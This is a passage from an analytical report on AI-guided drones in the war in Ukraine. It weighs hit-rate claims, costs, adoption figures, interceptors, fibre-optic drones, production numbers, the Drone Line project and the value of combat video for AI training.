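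Even a careful count of hits could mislead if units use the two kinds of drone against different targets. Vovchuk said his system made it worthwhile to attack targets protected by jammers, which had previously used up too many drones. Guided drones will look worse than they are if units save them for such targets, and better if the best-trained crews get them first. A raw comparison of hit rates can't separate these effects from the effect of the software.

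The first large test under common rules took place only in September 2026. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that seven companies each had up to three attempts to fly a drone 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies made the two hits needed to pass.

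This is encouraging, but it leaves the hit rate quite uncertain. If every team used all three attempts, the drones could have hit anywhere from 12 to 19 times out of 21, or 57 to 90 per cent. Luck also matters with so few flights. If every company's drone really hit 60 per cent of the time, each company would have about a 65 per cent chance of passing, and at least six of the seven would pass in nearly a quarter of such trials. The ministry does not mention jamming or a comparison group of pilots who steered by hand, so the test cannot show how much the software adds.

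The test shows that the technology has improved. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW). He said that guided drones had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Sixteen months later, drones from six companies overcame both problems in the same flight, although the test used fairly large drones, which may carry better cameras.

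Skilled pilots may gain little from AI guidance. In January 2026 the New York Times reported that the new weapons were brittle and often less precise than a skilled human, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Both findings make sense if guidance mainly brings beginners closer to expert performance. That would help an army that loses experienced pilots and has to train new ones quickly, but no single figure for the improvement would apply to every unit.

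### Hit rates and costs over the whole flight

Terminal guidance only helps a drone that gets near its target. If half of all drones reach the target area and pilots steering by hand hit with half of those, the total hit rate is 25 per cent. If software raises the hit rate among drones that arrive to 90 per cent, the total rises only to 45 per cent, because half the drones still never arrive. The table extends this example, assuming that an ordinary drone costs $500 and a guided one $600. All the numbers are illustrative.

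| Drone | Reach the target area | Hit, of those that arrive | Hit, of all launched | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered by hand, $500 | 50% | 50% | 25% | $2,000 |
| AI-guided, $600 | 50% | 90% | 45% | $1,333 |
| Steered by hand, $500 | 20% | 50% | 10% | $5,000 |
| AI-guided, $600 | 20% | 90% | 18% | $3,333 |
| AI-guided, $600 | 90% | 90% | 81% | $741 |

The guidance multiplies the number of hits by 1.8 whether half the drones reach the target area or only a fifth do. But the total hit rate cannot exceed the share of drones that arrive, so even with perfect terminal guidance, at least 80 per cent must arrive for 80 per cent to hit.

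This makes the popular figures hard to accept as stated. Lex said that about half of Ukrainian drones never reach their target. If that is typical, terminal guidance alone could not produce an 80 per cent hit rate. Either the figure covers only drones that have already locked on, or something else also helps many more drones survive the earlier part of the flight. That could be visual navigation on long routes, and a cruise mode or a better radio on short ones.

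Developers ran into this problem early. According to ISW, the head of a Ukrainian drone company said in summer 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to keep a connection after launch. The manufacturer who called the technology raw said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, but troops struggled to get guided quadcopters close enough to a target to use it.

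The final stage can also fail. ISW describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A realistic success rate for the final stage has to account for such errors, as well as decoys and bad weather.

Even so, guidance makes economic sense. If an ordinary $500 drone hits 30 per cent of the time, each hit costs about $1,667 in drones. A guided $600 drone that hits 80 per cent of the time costs $750 per hit, less than half as much. The 80 per cent figure is doubtful, but the guided drone costs only a fifth more, so it breaks even if it hits a fifth more often, or 36 per cent of the time.

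The extra $100 is realistic. Makarchuk estimated about $150 per drone in 2024 for a simple system that locks on to a shape. CSIS put The Fourth Law's module at about $50 to $100. Lyuba Shipovich, head of the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, told Kirichenko that AI targeting could cost as little as $25. The cheapest options may not save money, though. Viktor Sakharchuk of the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics told Kirichenko that poorly trained build-your-own kits flooded the front in 2024 and quickly failed.

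AI guidance saves less money when the pilot is good. A pilot who hits half the time with $500 drones spends $1,000 per hit, so a $600 guided drone that hits 80 per cent of the time saves a quarter, and one that hits 60 per cent of the time saves nothing. But each failed flight also uses up the crew's time and keeps them within reach of Russian fire for longer, so an army short of people might sensibly pay for guidance even if it spent the same amount on drones per hit.

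### How widespread are AI-guided drones?

AI-guided drones were rare in 2024. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, according to CSIS, equal to about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built. NORDA's 15,000 software units are similarly few compared with the 4 million drones Ukraine said it could produce annually. Kateryna Chernohorenko, then deputy defence minister, told Reuters that troops were using the systems in a targeted way, in special operations.

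ISW concluded in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale. Both had struggled with machine vision and had turned to fibre-optic drones, which were simpler and available sooner. ISW's conclusion depends partly on its strict definition of AI. It did not count a drone as fully AI-enabled if a person had to pick out the target for it to follow. Most of the drones that Ukrainian companies sell as AI drones would not meet that standard. But ISW also found that these simpler target-following systems were not yet in mass use.

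Trench Art dates the change to about the same time, reporting that short-range FPV drones got AI targeting on a large scale from 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones from 2026. The two accounts are compatible if most of the growth came in the second half of 2025. According to Newser's summary, by January 2026 the New York Times was describing drones on both sides that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own. One of these, the Bumblebee, from a venture backed by Eric Schmidt, can dive into its target after losing contact with its pilot.

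The autumn's press reports point in the same direction but contain few numbers. A soldier quoted by Radio Svoboda in October was delighted that AI detects a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see at all. NPR's reporter watched a company demonstration that month. In November the Austrian newspaper Kronen Zeitung ran the headline "We are at the turning point", and Fuchs (2026) wrote in *KI am Schlachtfeld* ("AI on the battlefield") that both sides use drones en masse and increasingly fly them with the help of AI. That is probably right, but "increasingly" could describe a rise in the share from 1 to 5 per cent or from 20 to 60.

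Official figures mostly count products, so they don't show how many drones carry AI software. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) gives the ministry's totals: more than 200 companies producing AI drones, more than 70 types of AI and machine-vision systems in use against Russian targets, and 46 AI products on the state's online weapons market. Those 70 types could all be mass-produced, or a few could be successful and the rest prototypes. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026) reports that Ukraine contracted for about $8 billion worth of drones in the first half of 2026, with FPV drones the largest share, but that total includes drones with and without AI.

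The most informative official statement came with the September test, when Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that the number of successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. It gave no starting number, so the total could still be very small. *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026), another ministry release, puts verified strikes by drone units at about 105,800 in January and about 200,200 in June. These figures make it possible to set some limits on the number of AI-guided strikes.

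If the ministry was comparing monthly figures and September's total was close to June's, there were at most about 20,000 AI-guided strikes in January, or 19 per cent of that month's total. With any more, a tenfold rise would have taken them above September's total for all strikes. The real share was probably much lower. A tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes would have brought a 1 per cent share in January to about 5 per cent by September, and a 5 per cent share to about 26 per cent. The tenfold figure fits either case. Part of the increase would have happened even if guided drones had kept the same share, because the total number of strikes nearly doubled in the first half of the year.

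The figure for the Hornet is firmer. A defence source confirmed to Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months, as Rozouvan reported in September. That is about 3,300 a month, which is use at scale for a drone that costs $10,000 or more. Even if every one had hit, they would have made up less than 2 per cent of a month's strikes at the June level. But this comparison understates their importance, because the ministry's total includes strikes on individual soldiers and motorcycles, while Hornets are used against trucks and supplies far behind the front.

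ISW's assessment is therefore out of date for Ukraine, at least for drones that a person points at a target. But according to ForUA, the ministry's goal is to equip every drone at the front with machine vision and AI, and in September the ministry said AI guidance still needed to be scaled up. In November, Firsov still described such methods as only emerging. Pilots probably still steer most short-range FPV drones manually.

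The ministry may well have the data to determine both the hit rates and how common AI-guided drones are. It verifies strikes, awards units points that they exchange for equipment, and uses the results to identify the most effective technologies. However, it currently publishes only the successful strikes. If it also published how many drones of each kind the units launched, and where, outsiders could work out hit rates for guided and unguided drones.

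### Interceptors and the Shahed figures

Air defence is a separate case because the target is a flying drone and the reported results are much better. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, long-range drones of Iranian design that carry explosives and crash into their targets. The Insider reported that Ukraine's air force raised its interception rate for Shaheds from 83 to 91 per cent in six months in 2026. At those rates, the number getting through fell from 170 to 90 out of every 1,000, a drop of almost half.

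The Insider does not attribute any of the improvement to AI, though it reports the improvement just after describing Merops, an interceptor drone from Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy that uses computer vision to detect, track and destroy targets in the air. It says Merops has proved effective against Shahed-type drones but does not give a number of interceptions.

In June 2026, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that another interceptor automated 95 per cent of the interception process. According to Fedorov in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), the operator selects a target in the software with one click, the drone flies towards it, and as it gets close, AI recognises the target and guides the drone in. The developer, a member of the Brave1 cluster, had taken it from prototype to successful combat use in less than a year.

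The 95 per cent figure describes how much of the work the machine does, not how often it hits. It is unclear how anyone would measure that share, since choosing the target takes one click but is arguably the most important step. The drone did shoot down a Shahed in a combat trial in the Kharkiv region, and *Ukrainian Drones Now Autonomously Down Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that Ukraine was already scaling the system up, but a successful trial doesn't show how many attempts failed. Euromaidan Press also gives 95 per cent as the share of Shaheds Ukraine was intercepting, which conflicts with The Insider's 91 per cent. The two sources may cover different periods or count decoys differently.

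The best evidence on AI's share comes from Maria Varenikova of the New York Times (2026), who reported in June that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November. By comparison, Russia launched 728 Shaheds and decoys on one night in July 2025, according to United24 Media. Raising the interception rate by eight percentage points in an attack of that size would take 58 more interceptions, perhaps as many as AI-assisted drones had achieved in seven months. AI terminal guidance can therefore explain only a very small part of the improvement in the interception rate, at least up to June.

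A much simpler explanation is that Ukraine had many more interceptors. It began deploying human-piloted ones in August 2025, according to Varenikova. By December the Defence Procurement Agency was supplying almost 950 a day (Militarnyi, *Ministry of Defense of Ukraine Increased Contracting of Interceptor Drones*), or more than 29,000 a month. In spring 2026 Fedorov said that the military had already received twice as many that year as in all of 2025. UNN's *The Ministry of Defense stated that the military has already received twice* (2026), which reported this, adds that the military shot down a record 33,000 enemy drones in March, including drones other than Shaheds. With more interceptors, crews can send a second one if the first misses and cover places that previously had none.

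The interception rate also depends on what Russia does. Yasir Atalan, who compiles data on Russian air attacks at CSIS, said in 2025 that large launches saturate the defences and that swarming and flying higher made the drones more effective. Smaller or less well-planned attacks would raise Ukraine's interception rate even if its defences stayed the same. But Euromaidan Press reported that by 2026 Russia had begun mounting jammers on its attack drones and using jet-powered versions that fly at 500–600 kilometres an hour. The interception rate rose despite these changes, which suggests that Ukraine's defences did improve.

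AI may have contributed in other ways, such as by helping to detect incoming drones or predict their routes. CSIS describes a Ukrainian phone app, ePPO, that lets civilians report drones they see and uses AI to estimate where the drones are heading. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many interceptions such tools add.

AI's share could grow quickly, because the jet-powered drones leave a human pilot less time to react, and jammers on the attack drones threaten the pilot's radio link. Both changes favour an interceptor that can finish the approach itself. In August 2026, two months after Varenikova's report, experts cited by RBC-Ukraine said that some systems already had software to help the operator lock on to a target in the air and hold it. The software they described was still an aid to human pilots.

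## Has software replaced hardware as the source of advantage?

Software has not replaced hardware as the main source of advantage in this war. It helps more drones hit their targets than it used to, but the number of drones, their parts and the way armies organise their crews still matter at least as much. By the autumn of 2026, the most common way to counter Russian jamming in one large Ukrainian force was to control drones through fibre-optic cable instead of by radio.

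The answer depends largely on how strictly one reads Kiro's column. Taken literally, its title means that drones no longer matter. A more reasonable reading is that both sides have plenty of drones, so software now decides whose drones succeed. A still more modest reading is that software is one growing factor among several.

### Drones' share of strikes

The drone war continues. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, by then the former defence minister, said that drones make over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). In June, while still minister, he had put the share at over 90 per cent. He also announced that drone units had hit more than 800,000 verified targets since January, including 181,000 in May, the Ukrainian site Holovne v Ukraini reported.

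Fedorov is an interested party, since he ran the ministry that bought the drones and was calling for an "Army of Robots" in September. The method of counting also favours drones. One of the people responsible for the points scheme explained in Ukrainska Pravda's *The Drone Line* (2025) that Ukrainian units need at least two videos of a hit to earn points for it. A drone films its own approach, and a second drone often films the result, whereas a mine's hit is filmed only if a drone happens to be watching. "Targets" also include drones, ground robots, warehouses and jammers as well as people. Fedorov counted roughly 167,000 Russian soldiers as killed or seriously wounded over the same months, equal to only about a fifth of the total number of targets.

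Kasapoglu gives a lower estimate in *Ukraine’s Drone War*, a July 2026 analysis for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. It attributes 70–80 per cent of both sides' casualties in 2025 to drones. Even at that share, drones caused far more casualties than any other weapon. If their dominance ends, algorithms may not be the reason. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, doubts that aerial drones will stay decisive in the long run because defences against them are developing so quickly.

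None of these figures shows whether software determines which drones succeed, because they don't distinguish strikes by AI-guided drones from strikes by drones that a pilot steers with a joystick.

### Fibre-optic drones

In flight, a fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass fibre about as thick as a human hair. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone as light, so jammers can't break the link and the pilot keeps a clear picture all the way to the ground, without the drone needing computer vision.

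Both armies first used fibre-optic drones in late 2023, according to Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones*. Russia was quicker to deploy them at scale, as Militarnyi's *The Kill Zone of Modern Warfare* acknowledges, but Ukraine has since followed. By September 2026 they made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*. The rest of Ukraine's forces may have a different mix. But the Guard includes the Azov Corps, which flies the AI-guided Hornet, so it is already familiar with AI.

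The Guard's results also improved. Its commander, Oleksandr Pivnenko, wrote for the news agency Ukrinform in November that in 2026 the frequency of hits had doubled and the frequency of destroyed targets had more than quadrupled. If both figures are right, the average hit became at least twice as likely to destroy its target. The cable may explain part of this improvement, because a clear picture in the last seconds should help a pilot aim for a weak spot. But Pivnenko also describes changes in command, training, technical support and technology, as well as growth in equipment and crews, and his totals don't show how much each contributed.

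Cable and software solve the same problem but have different limits. A cable drone can fly only as far as its reel allows. The usual range was about 20 kilometres when Militarnyi described the kill zone, and *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, mentions recorded cases of 50 kilometres. A Chinese company now sells reels of up to 100 kilometres in Russia, according to Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km* (2026), but this does not show that a drone has flown that far. The drone also has to lift the whole reel at take-off, so each extra kilometre of cable leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. An onboard computer weighs the same however far the drone flies, but terminal guidance covers only the last stretch of the flight, while the cable works from take-off to impact.

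Cost used to be a reason to choose the cable, or at least not a reason to avoid it. Then Chinese suppliers raised their prices in early 2026 from about $4–5 per kilometre to $20, and sometimes $30, according to Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. Some manufacturers had to fulfil existing contracts at a loss. The table shows what the fibre costs at the old and new prices, excluding the cost of winding it onto a reel.

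| Length of fibre | At $5 per km | At $30 per km |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | $50 | $300 |
| 20 km | $100 | $600 |
| 50 km | $250 | $1,500 |
| 100 km | $500 | $3,000 |

At the old price, 20 kilometres of fibre cost about as much as a terminal guidance module. At the highest new price, it costs more than an ordinary $500 FPV drone. A drone with $100 of fibre had to hit 1.2 times as often as a plain one to break even, and a drone with $600 of fibre has to hit 2.2 times as often. That can still be worthwhile where jamming is so heavy that plain drones rarely arrive, but not on a quiet stretch of front.

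The supply is also fragile. Ukrainian drones destroyed Russia's only fibre factory, in Saransk, in spring 2025, and Ukraine makes no optical fibre, according to 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber Optic*. The Moscow Times' *Russia Forced to Rely on Chinese Optical Fiber Imports* (2026) reports that Russian cable makers now depend entirely on Chinese imports. So both armies are bidding for Chinese fibre. One manufacturer in Shandong told a prospective buyer of 25,000 kilometres that its production was booked until the end of August because customers were buying "in insane volumes", according to The Insider. Ukraine may be the weaker bidder. The Financial Times, as relayed by the Russian state broadcaster's site Vesti, found that Ukrainian purchases are split among hundreds of companies and middlemen, which makes supplies harder to secure.

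Nobody seems to know how much fibre the war consumes. The Kyiv Post puts both armies' consumption at 50–60 million kilometres. The Financial Times forecast 146 million kilometres of demand from drone makers by the end of 2026, 155 per cent more than a year earlier, which implies about 57 million for 2025. That would fill almost 240,000 reels of 20 kilometres every month. But exports to Russia reached a monthly record of only 717,500 kilometres in November 2025, according to 404 Media, enough for about 36,000 such reels. According to Monitor's *Podatkovni centri sprožili krizo tudi na bojišču v Ukrajini* (2026) ("Data centres have triggered a crisis on the battlefield in Ukraine too"), each side makes tens of thousands of fibre-optic drones a month, which is closer to the export figure. The larger totals may include other uses, or they may be wrong.

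Part of the price rise comes from AI itself. Data centres need huge amounts of fibre, and the Ukrainian drone company BlueBird Tech reports a tenfold price increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage*. Cable is the main alternative to AI guidance, so if prices stay high, Ukraine may move to software mainly because of cost rather than performance.

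A satellite connection is a third option. Militarnyi reports that a Starlink terminal now costs less than a coil of fibre, and a pilot using one could in principle sit in a café in Kyiv. 404 Media reports that Ukraine has expanded its use of Starlink for attack drones. But a satellite connection is itself a radio link, and it depends on a foreign company.

Russia can respond to all three. In June 2026 the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported what an air-defence platoon commander with the call sign Varyag had told the Russian Defence Ministry. He said his troops use FPV drones, anti-aircraft guns and machine guns against Ukraine's heavy fibre-optic drones. He also gave electronic warfare a fifty-fifty chance of jamming such a drone, although its control link should be impossible to jam. He may have meant satellite positioning, which a drone may use for navigation even when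 it flies on a cable. The newspaper also cites a Russian war correspondent on a new device against Starlink-controlled drones. Each set reportedly covers about 20 square kilometres, and about 20 of them protect one supply road. Both men have an interest in making Russian defences sound effective.

Guns work against both AI-guided and cable drones, but the two differ in how Ukraine can recover from a Russian countermeasure. Once developers have retrained a neural network to identify targets despite a new paint scheme, they can copy it to thousands of drones at almost no cost. If Russia shoots down more cable drones, Ukraine has to build more of them and buy more fibre. Software has the advantage here, at least when the update works. But a person flying a drone by cable can, without any update, recognise a decoy that no developer anticipated.

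Fibre-optic drones can also wait in ambush, and Ukrainian troops increasingly use them this way, 24 Kanal reported in September, citing Business Insider. A radio-controlled drone sitting beside a road would normally lose its link behind the first hill, and any transmission could give it away. With a cable, the pilot can keep watching the road and choose when to attack. Software could replace the cable only by selecting which passing vehicle to hit without the pilot, which is full autonomy or close to it.

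Fibre-optic drones are strong evidence against the idea that software already decides which drones succeed. Russia and then Ukraine used a physical cable to get past jamming on a large scale while AI guidance was still spreading. The drones are weaker evidence about the future, because cable limits a drone's range and adds more weight and expense the further it flies, and software doesn't.

### Numbers and imported parts

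In March 2026, two months before Kiro's column, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, also announced a new technological stage of the war. The key to victory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *New phase of war* (2026), was faster production and deployment of unmanned systems. He attributed the wider kill zones to the growing capabilities of strike drones, but he emphasized quantity. A month later, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Drone Line units strike every fourth* (2026), Fedorov said that technological superiority was becoming the decisive factor. Technological superiority could include software, but also better motors, cameras and cables.

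Factories increase the number of drones launched, cables and visual navigation increase the share that reach the target area, and terminal guidance increases the share of those that hit. The number of hits is the product of these three figures, so raising any one of them by 20 per cent raises the number of hits by 20 per cent.

Ukraine's drone production has grown sharply. It was making over 4,000 a day in early 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Defense News* (2025). JLW Newsletter's *Modern Warfare* gives about 4 million for 2025 and a plan for 7 million in 2026, an increase of 75 per cent. If terminal guidance multiplied a drone's hits by 1.8, as in the earlier illustration, fitting it to every drone would raise total hits about as much as the planned increase in production. But most drones don't have it. If a quarter did, which is a generous guess, total hits would rise by 20 per cent,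 compared with 75 per cent from the extra drones. This comparison is rough, because a newsletter is a weak source for the 2026 plan.

This calculation suggests that the number of drones explains most of the past year's results, but software may be the cheaper way to improve on them. In the same illustration, guidance adds only a fifth to the price of a drone, whereas getting the same hits by building more drones would cost 80 per cent more and require more crews.

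An advantage also depends on what the other side has. Syrskyi said that Russia could already produce over 19,000 FPV drones a day, or about 6.9 million a year, which is almost exactly as many as all the military drones in Ukraine's reported plan. Roughly equal production could explain why both armies can kill so much, but not why one would be winning. Kiro could fairly argue that something else must then make the difference. That could be software, but it could also be training, tactics, better parts, or how many of the drones reach the crews who need them. Syrskyi claimed that Ukraine still had the advantage in the use of multirotor FPVs despite Russia's growing production. Among Ukraine's improvements, he mentioned the DOT-Chain Defense procurement system, which is software for ordering drones rather than steering them and had delivered 500,000 items to units in seven months.

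Russia planned to increase its drone units to 101,000 people by April, according to the same report. It would presumably not need so many pilots if algorithms could replace them. Syrskyi said Ukrainian forces had destroyed about 4,200 Russian drone operators' positions in February.

Both sides' production depends on imported parts. Kasapoglu writes that nearly all unmanned systems in Ukraine use materials or components from Chinese factories. China dominates production of flight controllers, motors, thermal cameras and battery cells, and it makes 90 per cent of the world's neodymium magnets, which electric motors need. Western equivalents exist for some parts, but drones built with them cost much more. The Ukrainian share of military procurement rose from 46 to 82 per cent in a year, according to RBC-Ukraine, but a drone can count as a domestic product if a Ukrainian company assembles it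 from Chinese motors and batteries.

AI increases this dependence in one respect, because a guided drone needs a processor in addition to an ordinary drone's parts. Kasapoglu cites Russia's V2U, a strike drone that appears to choose its own targets. Its computer reportedly combines a Chinese minicomputer with a module from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Better software can partly make up for a poor camera, but it cannot replace the camera. If China cut off motors or batteries, Ukraine would soon have very few drones on which to run its algorithms.

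### The Line of Drones

Kiro's column presented the Line of Drones, which most English-language sources call the Drone Line, as part of the shift to a war of algorithms. Ukraine's Defence Ministry had announced the project over a year before the column, on 9 February 2025. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to launch Drone Line project to enhance battlefield operations*, the project aimed to create a kill zone 10–15 kilometres deep in which Russian troops could not advance without heavy losses, and to combine infantry and drones in one system.

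The idea had already failed twice for reasons unrelated to technology. Ukrainska Pravda reports that Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then commander-in-chief, liked a similar plan in late 2023 but lost his post before anyone signed the orders. In 2024 the new Unmanned Systems Forces preferred to develop strikes at 60–100 kilometres and were not interested in the first 10–15. Their commander was also in conflict with Syrskyi. The third attempt, in early 2025, went to the Ground Forces under Mykhailo Drapatyi.

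The project began with five units: the K-2, Achilles and Rarog regiments, the Magyar's Birds brigade, and Phoenix, which belongs to the border guard. Organisers chose the units with the most confirmed hits in the ranking on Delta, the army's digital battlefield system. Some of the results were surprising, including Phoenix's consistent place near the top. Software contributed here by letting commanders promote units for their results rather than their connections.

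The chosen units then got money, people and priority in training. Phoenix's commander, Dmytro Oleksiuk, believed that each regiment had received 4 billion hryvnias (about $96 million) and Magyar's Birds 6 billion. If Phoenix and the three regiments each got 4 billion, the total was 22 billion, far more than the additional 4.6 billion that Militarnyi reported at the launch. The smaller figure may have been a first instalment. The Netherlands later contributed $880 million for FPV, reconnaissance and bomber drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone Line*.

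The project also changed where the units fought. Commanders had previously moved drone crews around to fill gaps, but now each unit was to stay on one part of the front, learn the terrain, coordinate with the local electronic-warfare teams and act as a second line behind weaker infantry. Planners calculated how many crews of each type they needed per kilometre to stop an attack. At the time, most Russian soldiers killed in the war died within 5 kilometres of the front. The units wanted to kill Russian soldiers before they reached their positions, at a distance of 10 kilometres, ideally 15–20, and eventually up to 50.

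Ukrainska Pravda's long account of this does not mention AI guidance. When asked about the project, an FPV pilot in one of the units said his company had grown from four assault groups to 13 since he joined, and that only the weather was holding them back.

By April 2026 the project had more than 1,000 crews. The ministry credits the project's units with one in four of the targets hit on the battlefield, and with killing or wounding more than 10,500 Russian soldiers in March. These figures do not isolate the project's own effect, because the organisers chose units that were already the best and would have had a large share of the hits anyway. Seven more units now receive support, and in one passage the ministry includes supported units in the one-in-four figure. Some of the gain also came from moving forces within the army. K-2 came out of the 54th Brigade, whose infantry then found it much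 harder to hold its positions, according to Ukrainska Pravda.

Russia has copied the project. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) explains that Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army started its own "Drone Line" in summer 2025, dividing 32 kilometres of front into 18 sectors. Drone crews had previously worked for their own regiment or brigade, but now each sector had assigned crews. One layer of crews covered the first 5 kilometres beyond the Ukrainian line, and another covered the next 5. The group in the deeper layer had a daily allocation of 560 drones, 111 of them fibre-optic. Elite detachments from Rubicon, Russia's centre for drone warfare, handled targets beyond 10 kilometres.

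The institute describes this as a way of organising crews and mentions no new guidance software. Near Kupiansk, Ukrainian units facing another Russian army that tried the idea found it effective. By autumn, the Center group of forces had about 1,700 drone crews, Russia's densest concentration on the front. This suggests that organisation and numbers can improve results considerably without new algorithms. The improvement has limits, though, since the Center group still failed to break through that autumn.

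How well Ukraine's zone works depends on what it has to keep out. Kasapoglu describes a no-man's-land extending about 10 kilometres on either side of the front, where drones threaten everything from tanks to small infantry teams. Russia still sends groups of two to five men through it to infiltrate Ukrainian positions. In February 2026 Fedorov said that Russia was losing 156 soldiers per square kilometre gained in the Donetsk region, and that more than 200 would make further advance impossible. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports these figures but does not say how the ministry counts losses. By Fedorov's measure, the zone was causing Russia very heavy losses but had not yet stopped its advances.

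### Combined arms or algorithms?

Drones depend on soldiers and other weapons to hold the front. Livingstone reports that in some sectors no more than 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres, and that Ukraine fills the gaps with drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and drone-directed artillery. Each covers for a weakness of the others. Mines still work in fog that grounds many drones. Artillery can destroy a cellar that an FPV drone's small charge would only damage. A few soldiers in a trench can force attackers to stop or bunch up, which makes them easier targets for the other defences.

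RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credits this combination with much of Ukraine's recent improvement. It describes Russian pressure as faltering and becoming intermittent, while Ukrainian casualties fall and brigades recover their strength. It attributes part of this to better use of drones, but much more to "a better integration of drones, infantry, artillery and other tools". It gives no figures to support this judgement, which is therefore an analyst's expert opinion. The judgement is still notable, because one would expect a discussion of AI drones to give the technology most of the credit.

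Ukraine has not fully solved integration either. Its Drone Line units have since moved to the Unmanned Systems Forces, and they usually don't answer to the corps commanders responsible for the ground below. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says this can cause friction and coordination problems. A better targeting algorithm would not resolve the question of which commander decides where the drones go.

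Kasapoglu makes the fullest case for the opposing view. He argues that the war has changed from a contest of platforms to one fought at machine speed and "dictated by algorithms". Drones, sensors, data and human commanders have merged into networks that find and strike a target faster than the enemy can respond, so the side that processes information faster gains the advantage. On this view, a drone is only the last part of a chain, and its guidance matters less than the network that sent it.

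Kasapoglu also gives a mathematical reason to focus on more than numbers. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations in which each side loses troops at a rate that depends on the opposing force's size and effectiveness. In the best-known version, a force's strength equals its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, so an army half the size of its enemy must be four times as effective to have an equal chance. The equations treat effectiveness as fixed, but Kasapoglu objects that a drone's effectiveness in Ukraine changes constantly. If a software update can raise it within weeks, a smaller army can compensate for its size in a way that isn't in Lanchester's model.

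That is a good argument for taking software seriously, but Kasapoglu also lists the operator's skill, jamming, terrain, the density of sensors, communications and countermeasures as things that change a drone's value. Because software is one factor among many, the list supports the modest reading of Kiro's thesis better than the ambitious one.

Kasapoglu's most striking evidence is Hedgehog 2025, a NATO exercise in Estonia. A Ukrainian team of about 10 people, using the Delta software, notionally destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 more strikes in about half a day, against an attacking force of several thousand. This shows how exposed an unprepared army is to drones that share information well. But the attackers moved as if nobody could see them, a mistake that experienced Russian units are less likely to make, and no second team attempted the same task without the software. His account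 of the war at sea is less favourable to AI. Ukraine's naval drones, which helped destroy or damage about 30 per cent of the naval forces centred on Russia's Black Sea Fleet, succeeded mainly because satellite links let people steer them for the whole journey.

*Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* takes a position between RUSI's analyst and Kasapoglu, treating cheap drones, digital platforms and decentralised decisions as parts of one system. If this is right, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the advantage comes from software, because having more drones makes a faster network for finding targets more useful, and vice versa.

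The main lesson of Kasapoglu's report is the value of large numbers of cheap drones that people command and can keep updating. This lesson gives hardware and software roughly equal weight. Kasapoglu does not claim that the old kind of war is over. In a later interview about the report, he said that technology "compresses military arithmetic; it does not abolish it", and that humans still have to hold the trenches.

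## What is Ukraine's combat video worth for training AI?

Developers need pictures to retrain a neural network, and Kiro believes that Ukraine has a unique supply. The figure in Censor.NET's summary, millions of hours of combat video, is plausible. But it is a poor measure of the video's value, because developers can use only a tiny part of it without much more work. Russia also has a large archive.

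### Who holds the footage?

The figure of 2 million hours seems to come from one man, Oleksandr Dmitriev. In December 2024 he told Reuters that his non-profit system, OCHI ("eyes" in Ukrainian), had collected that much drone video since 2022, from more than 15,000 crews (Hunder, 2024, *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*). Dmitriev also advises the Defence Ministry, according to dev.ua's *Food for AI*. He said an AI that learned from two million hours would "become something supernatural". He was discussing OCHI with interested foreign allies at the time, so he had a reason to make the archive sound valuable.

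In 2022, OCHI was meant to show commanders the video from all the crews near them, side by side on one screen. The team later realised that the video would be useful as a record of the war and began to store it. Because nobody designed OCHI as an archive for AI, it contains whatever the drones happened to film.

Dmitriev's numbers are at least consistent with each other. Two million hours in under three years is about 2,000 hours a day. If that footage fills the 5 or 6 terabytes a day he reported, each hour takes up 2.5 to 3 gigabytes, which is normal for compressed high-definition video.

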